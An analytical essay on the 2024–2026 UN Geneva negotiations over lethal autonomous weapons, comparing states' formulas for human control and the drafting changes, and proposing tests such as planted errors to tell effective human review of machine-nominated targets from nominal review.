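Israel also has a practical interest, because its industry builds the Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars by itself. Engineers, testers and commanders make many judgements before a Harpy takes off, but none of them needs to have made a judgement about the particular radar it finds or who is standing next to it. Whether Israel's formula is demanding therefore depends on whether judgements made months earlier can replace that one, as they probably can for a radar in a desert.

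### Russia, China and India

In its papers to the GGE, Russia accepts that people should keep control over autonomous weapons, but it holds that each state should decide on the forms and methods. It treats "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no established legal meaning. The methods it mentions include limits on targets, area and time, and the ability to intervene. Reuters reported in March 2026, in a story carried by bdnews24 (2026), that Russia and the United States both oppose new binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient.

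The United States and Russia object to a control standard for nearly opposite reasons. American delegates dislike it because each state would apply it differently, while Russia wants each state to be free to do so. The Russian formula would add almost nothing to a treaty, because no party could ever show that another had broken the rule if the accused state decided what the rule required.

China offers a prohibition, but of a very narrow class. Its papers of 2018 and 2022 describe unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features:

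- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control during the whole of the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and develop beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics on the Chinese list, hardly any real weapon qualifies. Even an anti-personnel mine would not count, because although it is lethal, works without anyone's involvement, keeps working even if its user wants it to stop, and can't tell a soldier from a child, it does not learn. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target is also indiscriminate and already unlawful under IHL, so the Chinese list would ban little that armies may use now.

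China's five-feature definition allows it to support a prohibition without giving up weapons it might want to build, which is presumably part of the attraction. A more generous interpretation is that China wants to start with machines that nobody would defend. States could treat the list as a first step if they no longer required a weapon to have all five features. A ban on weapons that nobody can stop, or on weapons that change their own functions after launch, would have real effects, and the ICRC wants something close to the second ban.

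India has focused more on the forum and on fairness between states than on the content of control. It has argued that binding rules would be premature and that the CCW is the right place for the discussion. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in December 2023. In the early talks it also asked for an outcome that would not widen the technology gap between states. India's concern is reasonable, given that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty gave permanent privileges to the states that had tested first. A rule on human control need not have the same effect, since it would also bind advanced armies, but it might if it required expensive testing.

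### Türkiye's reservations

In September 2026, Türkiye took a narrow view of what it was accepting in the Geneva text. According to a transcript that the UN produced by speech recognition, its delegate said the text's references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She also said the text should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

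She also said that Türkiye understands the word "must", which appears in several paragraphs, as referring to obligations that each state already has. This matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed duty of precautions and the duty to review new weapons. Custom, the unwritten law that grows out of consistent practice, can also bind a state. To keep the wording from later binding her government in this way, she added that accepting the text did not amount to acknowledging these rules as custom.

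Türkiye also said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and development or require states to share source code or training data. It is a major exporter of armed drones, so its concern for industry is understandable. But withholding code and data would leave outsiders with less to examine when checking whether a drone's user could really control it.

Türkiye and Ireland may not differ much on how much human control is needed. Ireland's 2018 definition does not require constant direct control either, and a commander could satisfy it by making a decision before launch. The two governments disagree about whether a new law should impose the requirement. Their positions illustrate SIPRI's (2025) finding that states weigh more considerations than they express in the multilateral debate, which can make the debate look, falsely, like a simple choice for or against negotiating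 a treaty.

### One munition, two attacks

Suppose a commander believes that six enemy armoured carriers of one model are somewhere in 10 km² of open farmland. He launches a loitering munition that will search the area for up to an hour and dive at the first vehicle that matches that model's profile. Nobody selects the individual vehicle, but an operator watches the video and can call off the dive.

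A second attack is the same except that the 10 km² area includes part of a busy town and the munition has no link to an operator after launch. All the states in the table accept that IHL applies to both attacks. The verdicts cover what each state's wording on human control would require beyond IHL, and most are interpretations because no government has ruled on this case.

| Formula | Farmland, with a link | Town, without a link | What decides it |
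|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland (2018) | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Whether a vehicle model is an "identified target set", and whether anyone can ensure a lawful strike |
| Brazil | Allowed | Forbidden | Whether someone can oversee the attack |
| United States | Allowed after senior approval | Allowed after senior approval, if lawful | Approval of the weapon, then IHL |
| Britain | Allowed | Doubtful | Whether preset parameters are enough in a town |
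| Israel | Allowed | Unclear | Whether judgement before launch is enough |
| Russia | Allowed | For the user's state to decide | The state's own view of control |
| China | Not "unacceptable" | Not "unacceptable" | The munition neither learns nor attacks regardless of target |
| India | No extra limit | No extra limit | IHL |
| Türkiye | No extra limit | No extra limit | IHL |
| Geneva text (2026) | Allowed if control suits the context | Doubtful | What "context-appropriate" requires |

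All of these wordings probably permit the attack over farmland. The seven states' proposal would not obviously have changed that, because "prohibit or restrict" allows a munition with a narrow target profile, a small area and an operator who can abort. A government that says a control requirement would force it to give up all its loitering munitions is therefore exaggerating, unless it expects the strictest reading of Ireland's "identified target sets" to prevail.

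The formulas diverge over the town, though less than the table suggests. An attack in which nobody can judge whether the strikes will be lawful may already violate IHL, and if it does, the American, Indian and Turkish positions prohibit it too. The formulas differ when the commander can defend the attack, for example by arguing that the profile almost never matches a civilian vehicle, that few people are likely to be near a carrier, and that the target is worth the risk. Under IHL alone, his critics have to show that this assessment was unreasonable, usually without seeing the intelligence he used. Under Brazil's formula, they would only have to show that nobody was overseeing the munition.

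The commander could also try to change the category by changing his order, for example from any carrier of that model to "those six carriers" in the dawn photographs. The 2023 American directive distinguishes between a particular formation that an operator has selected and a model of vehicle. The Chair of the Geneva talks made much the same distinction in September 2026, explaining that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the attackers have determined themselves. A weapon still falls within the Geneva characterisation if the system chooses targets from within a class.

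But if the munition's sensor recognises only the model, it will dive at a seventh carrier as readily as at the six, even one taking wounded soldiers to hospital. The new order would not change the munition's behaviour. It would make a difference only if the commander had a weapon that can follow the six vehicles from the photographs, or an area small enough that no other carrier is likely to enter it within the hour.

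## How changes of wording altered the Geneva text, 2024 to 2026

The distinction between six chosen carriers and any carrier of the same model was one of the last points the Geneva group settled. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had put forward the first rolling text in the summer of 2024. The group adopted the final version overnight on 4–5 September 2026. When he presented it to a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week, he said the group had held thirty days of formal sessions over three years, as well as many informal consultations.

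Paragraph numbers changed between versions, so a citation by number is hard to trace without the version's date. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the 2026 documents, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the earlier ones.

| Date | Version | Bearing on control |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | First rolling text | Already mentioned deactivation and self-destruction |
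| 26 November 2024 | Rolling text | Starting point for the March 2025 session |
| 12 May 2025 | Rolling text | Restricted use to military objectives by nature |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | No requirement of predictability or explainability |
| 5 June 2026 | Rolling text without its "boxes" | Predictability and explainability back in |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | Contained the June text |
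| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | No rule on manufacture and transfer |
| 4–5 September 2026 | Adopted report | Predictability and explainability out again, along with ethics |

Even the December 2025 text recorded only provisional agreement, since nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus". Delegations could therefore reopen any sentence until the last night. Much of what they said is known from unofficial transcripts that the UN makes by speech recognition. These sometimes get a word wrong, which matters when the dispute is over individual words.

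### Which weapons the text covers

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS covers a weapon only if it can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. This excludes some weapons whose operators have only nominal control. For example, a company might build a loitering munition that finds a vehicle, shows its operator a symbol on a map, and gives him three seconds to press a key. He has no video and cannot tell what the symbol stands for, but pressing the key is an intervention, at least formally, so the text does not cover the munition. It would if the company removed the key, even though the operator would lose no real control.

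In 2024 the draft had a sentence that included systems needing only "nominal human input", so the munition would still have been covered despite the key. That sentence was gone by December 2025, and nothing in the Chair's explanation of the final paragraph suggests that it was restored.

One reasonable objection to that sentence is that whether a person's input is nominal depends partly on the person and the day. The sentence might cover a munition when a tired crew approves everything but not when a careful crew checks, and an official who reviews the weapon before purchase cannot know which crew will use it. However, much also depends on the weapon's design. No operator can exercise judgement with only three seconds and a bare symbol on the screen. Drafters could have limited the sentence to weapons that give their operators no real chance to decide.

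Even with that sentence, the text might not have applied to the man with the list of forty locations. It covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, and his list may not be part of one if it reaches the aircrew by email. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that the American military used a chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. If a person then ordered each strike, even as a formality, the Geneva text probably would not apply.

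Delegates also disagreed about the word "identify". Campaigners usually speak of weapons that select and engage targets. The Geneva text adds "identify" and joins the three verbs with "and", so it covers only weapons that do all three without a person. If an analyst marked every truck in a valley as hostile and a munition then chose which trucks to hit and when, the munition's owner might argue that the text did not cover it because a person had identified the targets.

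That argument looks weak, because a munition can hardly pick out a truck without identifying it in some sense. But a definition should not depend on which sense of "identify" a government prefers. In September 2025 the Chair circulated "additional thoughts" on the critical functions, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegates discussed new ICRC wording on them. The December text kept all three verbs.

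Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged delegates that month to keep the characterisation broad and let the prohibitions and obligations determine which weapons are banned or restricted. The advice is sound for a treaty on control, because the main question is which weapons a person controls well enough, and the drafters should answer it in the rules rather than in the scope paragraph.

The final wording is broader in one respect. The December text covered a weapon that "can" do these things, and the September text covered one that "is capable of" doing them. On 4 September, before adoption, the Chair said in a formal session that the United Nations transcribed that the test is what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its design purpose or primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

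On this reading, a drone that can either ask for confirmation or attack by itself is covered in both modes, and its maker cannot exclude it by describing the second mode as a test function. This closes part of the gap left by the lost sentence. A munition is covered if its operator can switch off the request for a key press, because it can then attack without one, but it is still not covered if the software makes the key press compulsory. The Chair's statement does not settle whether a munition is covered when a later update could remove that requirement, and a manufacturer could exploit this.

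The word "lethal" in the title excludes little, because the December text also covers weapons that damage objects or injure people without killing anyone. It probably also covers the ship and vehicle defences that many navies and armies own, though it leaves room to exclude certain types later. States that own such weapons could accept this wide scope because it does not make the weapons unlawful and brings few new duties.

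The Chair's other recorded reading concerned the phrase "specific group of targets". Under the December text, a weapon stayed covered by the characterisation when a human operator set the parameters of its targets. The September text splits this point into two sentences. The weapon is still covered if a person defines a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but apparently not if a person has chosen a specific group of targets.

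As the Chair explained it, the attackers must "have themselves determined" such a group. The word "themselves" could become important if decision-support software draws a circle around six vehicles and a planner accepts it without looking. By the ordinary meaning of the Chair's words, the planner would not have determined that group himself, so the weapon would remain covered. This is perhaps the only place in the final negotiation where someone clearly distinguished a person's own choice from approval of a machine's choice.

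But the distinction is in the record of a meeting, not in the paragraph itself. The negotiators of the blinding-laser protocol wrote the American explanation of "specifically designed" into the text so that nobody could dispute it later. In 2026, by contrast, the Chair read his explanations aloud and asked whether anyone wanted to speak. Türkiye's delegate spoke but said she would not discuss that paragraph. If a future treaty copied the paragraph, people interpreting the treaty could consult the meeting record where the wording was unclear, but a government that disliked their reading could reply that it had never agreed to that reading.

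### The five measures of December 2025

The December text refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the word "meaningful". "Judgement" is the American noun, "control" is the noun its critics preferred, and "context-appropriate" is close to Britain's adjective. According to the text, this judgement and control are necessary to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law.

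Like Britain's formula, the phrase does not specify who decides what the context requires. In 2025 the Chair submitted a background paper on the phrase and the critical functions, and delegates were still arguing about the phrase's meaning that September. His summary of the adopted text a year later used no adjective. If the text also dropped the adjective, it requires whatever amount of control is needed to comply with the law, and states disagree about how much that is.

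Five measures gave the phrase some content in December.

| Measure in December 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Human chain of command, human assessment of legal duties, regard for ethics | Chain of command survived; ethics did not |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Probably survived |
| No significant change to the mission by the machine without a person | Survived |
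| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | Probably survived |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Restriction to military objects gone by July 2026 |

The two entries marked "probably" rest on indirect evidence. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final text lost and includes neither measure. The newspaper reports do not mention their deletion either.

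The limits on scale are the most useful of the five because they apply before launch and do not depend on an alert operator. The text also requires "those responsible for their use" to be able to anticipate and control the effects.

The deactivation measure does not require anyone to supervise the weapon, because it calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A munition that nobody can recall meets the measure if it attacks whatever it finds for six hours and then destroys itself when its battery runs low.

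The rule against self-modification would stop a machine from changing its own mission, for example through learning during the attack. Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that the machine may still act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. That is a natural reading, but a broad authorisation can then make the rule useless. If a commander authorises the destruction of all radars in a province for a month, the machine can attack any of them in that time without changing its mission.

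Removing the perimeter had little effect because the limits on scale already include geographical scope, but removing the restriction on targets mattered more. The ICRC wanted that restriction restored and also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July 2026 draft did not contain. The restriction may already have loosened by December 2025, when the draft referred to "military objects" rather than military objectives by nature. Under that wording, a government could argue that a civilian truck carrying ammunition had become a military object.

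### Predictability, understanding and the position of one word

An earlier draft required weapons to be predictable and explainable, but the December 2025 text left this out. Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft required weapons to work in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. A user can foresee what a predictable weapon will do, and a reliable weapon does it consistently. Investigators can reconstruct what a traceable weapon did, and people can find out why an explainable weapon did it.

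The Geneva text still contained the requirement on 3 September. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the Chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the requirement's terms as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning. He tried to keep the terms by adding an explanation of what each one required, but two nights later they were no longer in the text.

The dropped predictability requirement partly survives in another rule, which prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects would break that rule by using it. The explainability requirement, also dropped, would have been hard to enforce, because engineers often cannot say why a system that learned from examples chose one object over another. It could forbid most such systems if it were strict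 and would have no effect if it were loose.

The deletion of traceability is the hardest to defend on technical grounds, since a weapon can record its sensor readings and still attack just as well. An army might not want such records because an enemy could capture them or a prosecutor could ask for them. Without them, investigators would struggle to tell whether an operator had any real influence on a strike.

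A smaller change may matter as much. Under the December wording, states were to ensure, through testing, guidance and training, that operators and people in the chain of command understood the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. On 3 September the Chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the new draft states were to ensure that these things "can be understood". His summary of the adopted text uses the same verb.

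The Chair was right that no government can guarantee that an officer understands a weapon, but governments can test officers, as they test pilots. A clear manual that the officer never read might satisfy the new wording, because he could have understood the weapon by reading it. The American formula has the same weakness, since it requires only that a weapon allow people to exercise judgement.

The order of the nouns also seems to have changed. The December text has "human judgement and control", but Türkiye's delegate and the Chair both refer to "control and human judgment" when describing the final text. Human Rights Watch also puts control first, describing the requirement as human control and judgement. The evidence is imperfect, because the transcript of the Chair's speech has "controlling human judgment" in one place, presumably a mishearing.

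In the Chair's word order, "human" clearly modifies only "judgment", whereas most readers of the earlier order would apply it to "control" as well. If the text adopts the Chair's order, a state could argue that software may exercise the control as long as a person exercises some judgment, perhaps at the design stage. On that reading, a command system that assigns targets to a hundred drones would count as control.

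Nobody at the September meetings is known to have defended that reading, and it is strained because the same text keeps a human chain of command. A careful lawyer would still prefer the old word order, because the phrase alone no longer rules out machine control. Ruling it out now depends on the surrounding paragraphs.

### Ethics, design and the wider law

The December text called for "due regard for ethical considerations" when people assess the legality of an attack. This was a mild duty that a commander could have met with brief reflection. But deleting the reference leaves much less support in the text for objections to autonomous weapons that apply even when a machine obeys IHL perfectly, such as those based on dignity or on a soldier's freedom to show mercy.

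Deleting "design" and "development" has more practical consequences. Under the December text, states had to take the prohibitions and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of the weapons. Engineers decide how much time an operator gets, what he sees and whether he can abort. A commander who receives a munition without a data link cannot add one just before an attack. If the rules apply only to use, they fall on commanders and operators, who are least able to change the weapon. Some duties that apply before use remain. Türkiye's delegate referred to legal reviews in paragraph 37 of the September text, and the Chair reported that the adopted version has measures for reducing risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

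In December the purpose of the control requirement was compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch reports that the final text refers only to IHL, but the Chair described the purpose as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". If those are the exact words, a lawyer could argue that human rights law is still included, because it continues to apply during war. States that hold that IHL alone governs targeting would disagree. The change matters less for policing, because the CCW does not cover it.

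### "Shall", "must", "should" and a prohibition that is missing

In treaties, "shall" creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. Drafters of a non-binding text often use "must" to restate an existing duty. The text lost a paragraph on 3 September because of this difference. The December version of that paragraph provided that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

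The Chair explained that some delegations refused "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" would have turned existing obligations into advice. He removed the paragraph and suggested that it might return in negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal, and Armenia regretted the absence of any mention of transfers.

The Chair's choice was reasonable, because a recommendation not to build unlawful weapons could imply that building them is permitted. But it left the text with no rule about making or selling autonomous weapons. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions both have such a rule, which stops a weapon before anyone has to judge a particular attack.

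The text never used a strong verb for the control requirement. In the December version, control "is needed" and states "should" ensure it through the five measures, "inter alia" (among other things). A government could adopt none of the five, choose others, and still claim to follow the text. Türkiye's delegate listed six paragraphs of the September version that use "must", though she said the list was incomplete. It does not include paragraphs 35 and 36, which appear to contain the control requirement and its measures.

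The text does not prohibit any weapon for lack of human control, which matters more than its choice of verbs. The December draft prohibited the use of inherently unlawful weapons, of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and of any autonomous weapon against civilians. All three prohibitions follow from existing IHL, and the rule against attacking civilians already applies to other weapons, such as rifles. Human control appears in the text only as a means of complying with the law, which is close to the position the United States has long defended.

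The rule on anticipating effects comes nearest to a prohibition of uncontrolled weapons. It applies if the effects "cannot be anticipated", but it does not specify by whom. A manufacturer may know exactly how a munition behaves in a town, while the lieutenant who launches it has no idea. The lieutenant's government could then argue that the prohibition does not apply, because the manufacturer can anticipate the effects. The measure on limiting scale refers to the people responsible for the weapon's use, but it is only a recommendation. Including that wording in the prohibition would have banned one kind of nominal control.

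A clause that might have gone further was dropped on the last day. IANS, again relaying the Post, reports that the United States and Russia removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. This could have meant approving the types of target before launch, which armies mostly do already, or reviewing each target. The второй reading would have forbidden autonomous attacks altogether, because the text defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without a person. Governments developing such weapons would understandably not leave that ambiguity in place, but it is less clear why they could not agree to the milder version.

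### The last two days

On Thursday 3 September the group seemed close to agreement, and South Korea's delegate said the group had already reached it. Switzerland called the revised draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. Belgium thought that "the only way to build from here is up", and Brazil considered further dilution "untenable".

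The American delegate was also encouraging. He thought the draft dealt well with two of the three tests Switzerland had named, because it combined prohibitions with regulation and gave later work a solid enough basis. He described the third test, whether the draft stated the law correctly, as a technical exercise.

On Friday, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. That evening the Chair suspended the formal session and "stopped the clock", so that a decision taken after midnight would still count as Friday's. According to the Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. The UN switched off its cameras, and observers had to leave. The American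 and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

Neither government answered the Post's questions. Human Rights Watch names the same two states, and Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. These accounts all come from people who wanted a stronger text or from unnamed sources, but they are consistent with one another and with the drafts.

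The objection that the text should state the law accurately can explain the change involving "shall", and also the narrowing to IHL if a delegation doubted that other law applies. It does not explain the deletion of predictability very well, because a text can use "should" to recommend something that the law does not yet require. A delegation that wanted only accuracy could have accepted predictability as a recommendation. Deleting it suggests a wish to avoid the standard itself, perhaps because a recommendation that everyone has accepted can later be cited in arguments about what the law requires.

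American diplomats were negotiating this standard while the Pentagon was revising its own directive. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September.

Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium also had a veto. They had said the draft could not be weakened any further, but they joined the consensus after the deletions. A state can use a veto to improve a text only if others believe it would accept having no text. Russia wanted the talks to continue, but it saw no need for new rules, and failure would have left it free to develop its weapons. The states that wanted a treaty needed a text to take to the Review Conference in November.

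Before the text was public, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide on its future work, but did not recommend negotiations.

### From 76 states to a two-year mandate

Support for negotiations was growing at the same time. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the 128 parties (55%). Because the CCW decides by consensus, this majority has moral weight but cannot make decisions on its own.

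In October a much larger group of states voted for a resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament. According to A News, the ICRC described the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The 76 states had expressed support for negotiating binding rules in Geneva, but an "instrument" need not be binding. The vaguer word is easier to support, which partly explains the gap of 87 states.

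Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked the Review Conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC also wanted negotiations in 2027.

The conference opened on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on the 21st. Világgazdaság's *Megállapodtak a „gyilkos robotokról” szóló ENSZ-tárgyalások folytatásáról* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business daily, reports that Russia repeatedly objected and proposed amendments on the Friday. Delegates debated only whether to negotiate or continue consultations, and in what framework, and did not discuss particular rules, according to 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"*, which cites Deutsche Welle.

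Countries agreed that a group of experts would "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

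Reactions were divided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, who described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

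Critics may have attached too much importance to the loss of the verb "negotiate". In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. The word "convention" had already made clear that the result would be binding. The Geneva text refers to an "instrument" and leaves its legal nature open, and replacing "elaborate" with "negotiate" would not have changed that.

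The group has made progress since 2021. Human Rights Watch reported that year that the previous Review Conference had agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures during ten days of meetings in 2022. It mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel, and counted 40 countries in favour of new law. Five years later, the group has an agreed characterisation, a set of elements and a mandate that names an instrument. It has two years to produce one and still decides by consensus.

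### Wording, the veto and military interest

Better drafting could repair some of the text's weaknesses. The text lets a key press take a munition out of scope, uses the phrases "can be understood" and "and/or", and does not say who must anticipate the effects. A government that wanted effective control could overlook any of these in a hurry, just as it could sign a text in which the word "human" had changed position.

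The consensus rule allowed the United States and Russia to remove clauses that, according to Human Rights Watch, most other delegations supported. Under majority voting, 65 of the 128 parties could have kept them. But the rule does not explain why the two countries objected while Australia, Japan, South Korea and France, which also have modern armed forces, were ready to accept the draft of 3 September. The United States and Russia objected because they think existing law is enough and because they are developing the weapons. Nobody outside the two governments can tell how far their legal view follows from their military interest, and it made little difference to the negotiators.

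The November conference was a rough test of how much the wording mattered. By then the United States and Russia had removed the language they disliked most, but they still opposed binding rules. If those clauses had been their main concern, they should have been more willing to let negotiations begin. Probably no version of the elements would have won them over, although the weaker text may have helped to secure the two-year mandate.

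Many diplomats would answer that a weaker text the main military powers accept is better than a stronger one they ignore. These powers build and export the weapons, so a treaty without them would leave most of the danger in place. In September, France and Portugal reminded colleagues that they were not negotiating a treaty, and France added that later work could refine the text. Other states can now hold Russia and the United States to a written statement that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement.

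That last advantage exists only if the statement requires something. The week after adoption, Russia's delegate welcomed the report, but said in the same speech that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of control. He evidently did not think the text obliged Russia to change a weapon or procedure, and given the wording, he may well be right.

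Belgium's hope that the text can only be strengthened is also uncertain. The language on predictability was removed, restored and removed again within a year. Every addition before 2028 will need the agreement of the same governments, which can present the September text as the most they will accept. A weak clause on control could even do harm, because a defence ministry could defend a strike that someone had approved in three seconds by saying that it followed the standard to which all 128 parties had agreed.

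The case for the weaker text is much stronger for the characterisation than for the control requirement. States had failed for a decade to agree on which weapons they were discussing. They now have a paragraph, accepted by the military powers, that covers weapons by what they can do, regardless of what their makers call them. Willing states could copy that paragraph into their own treaty, add the sentence on nominal input, and prohibit weapons that no person effectively controls. The United States and Russia would probably stay out, but they would find it harder to claim that nobody knows what an autonomous weapon is.

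Until 2028, supporters of a treaty can work on the Geneva instrument while preparing a stronger one elsewhere, without having to choose between them. The possibility of a stronger instrument might make opponents more flexible about the Geneva one. But armies will buy and use these weapons in the two years before 2028, and a government that owns thousands of them by then will be less willing to accept a definition that forbids them.

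## How to tell effective control from nominal control

An operator's rejection rate is weak evidence of effective control. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects exactly those 50, while a careless one rejects 50 at random. Both have a rejection rate of 5%, but on average the careless reviewer catches only two or three of the wrong nominations and approves about 47.

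*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. The comparison would expose the man with the list of forty locations if he had approved everything for a year. But the careless reviewer would pass, because he overrides 5% of nominations and the machine is wrong 5% of the time. If his superiors told him which rate they expected, he could override just enough nominations to match it.

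### Planted errors

To tell the two reviewers apart, an examiner has to know which nominations are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant some wrong ones. If the list contains 20 planted errors, the careful reviewer should find nearly all of them and the careless reviewer about one. The chance that the careless reviewer finds ten or more by luck is roughly one in a hundred million.

Airports already test security officers with planted cases. Their software projects X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags, and records whether the officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these events, covering 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The officers' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items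 through the checkpoint. Planted cases can therefore measure a real skill, even though officers in an earlier study found about a third of the images unrealistic.

The airport data also help estimate how many planted cases an examiner needs. About 100 cases per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and preferably above 0.9, if a score has consequences for the officer. A reliability of 0.9 would need nearly 390 cases per officer, according to the formula they use to predict reliability from the number of cases.

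If 3% of the locations on the man's list were planted, he would see about 1.2 per shift. Collecting 100 would take 83 shifts, or about four months of work, but collecting the 20 needed to expose a reviewer who rejects at random would take only 17. An army could therefore detect nominal review fairly quickly, but should wait longer before ranking its reviewers or punishing one for a mediocre score.

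Planting errors is more dangerous in targeting than at an airport, because a false target that a reviewer misses stays on a strike list, while an officer who misses a projected gun has only let through an ordinary bag. The software would need a safeguard that removes every planted case before the list reaches anyone who can fire. Unless the army fully trusts this safeguard, it should plant errors only in exercises or replays of old cases, though reviewers may try harder there because they know it is a test.

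The test covers only errors that the examiner can invent. An examiner can easily plant the coordinates of a known school, but building a convincing file on a man whom the software has wrongly marked as a militant is harder, because the examiner has to be sure that he isn't one. The examiner must also count wrongful refusals. The airport data omit the equivalent, false alarms over harmless bags.

A poor score can have several causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that whether people catch a machine's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. To find the cause, an examiner could give the same planted cases to three groups of skilled reviewers. The first would work under the usual time limit, the second without a limit, and the third without a limit and with the original images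 and intercepts. If only the third group did well, the problem would be what the reviewers' screens show.

### Time, understanding and refusals

Decision times are easy to record, and a very short one can prove that control was nominal. If a competent person needs five minutes to check a location and the median review takes 20 seconds, at least half of the reviews are too short to be proper checks. A long review is much weaker evidence that control was effective, because the reviewer may have spent the time on something else. A median can also hide the worst periods. A reviewer might take five minutes per target in a quiet month and ten seconds on the night of an offensive, when the consequences are greatest, so examiners should look at the busiest hours separately.

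An examiner could test what a reviewer understood by interrupting a random sample of his decisions before anyone knows the outcome. The reviewer would have to explain what connects the target to the enemy, what else might produce the same sensor readings, and what would have made him refuse. The examiner should check the answers against a recording of the screen, because people can sincerely remember evidence they never saw. Even so, a well-trained officer who gives excellent answers when questioned may not think about any of this during ordinary reviews.

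*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This record is good evidence of independent thought, but the method needs adapting when the machine selects which locations to examine, because the reviewer then knows that each one has been flagged. The software could mix flagged locations with ordinary ones and withhold the scores until the reviewer has answered, though this would take more of the reviewer's time.

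Reviewers who find errors have no control if their refusals don't change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. For targeting, an inspector could take every refusal from one month and find out what happened to each location. If a second officer approved the same locations an hour later without new information, the refusals only delayed the strikes. But a superior may have reversed a refusal because of better intelligence, so the inspector has to read the reasons for each reversal as well as count the reversals.

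Pressure on reviewers is harder to detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people whose managers measure their output must be able to override a machine without damaging their careers. An inspector could compare the appraisals and postings of officers who often refuse targets with those of their colleagues. But the numbers would usually be small, and few commanders would write in an appraisal that an officer had refused too many targets.

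### Checklists and tests

Many organisations will prefer a checklist to testing real overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for civilian systems under the European Union's AI Act. With a checklist, an assessor might confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This is cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass. Tests with real overseers produce better evidence, but they require specialists, and the results may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance whether to do so after each software update or change of staff.

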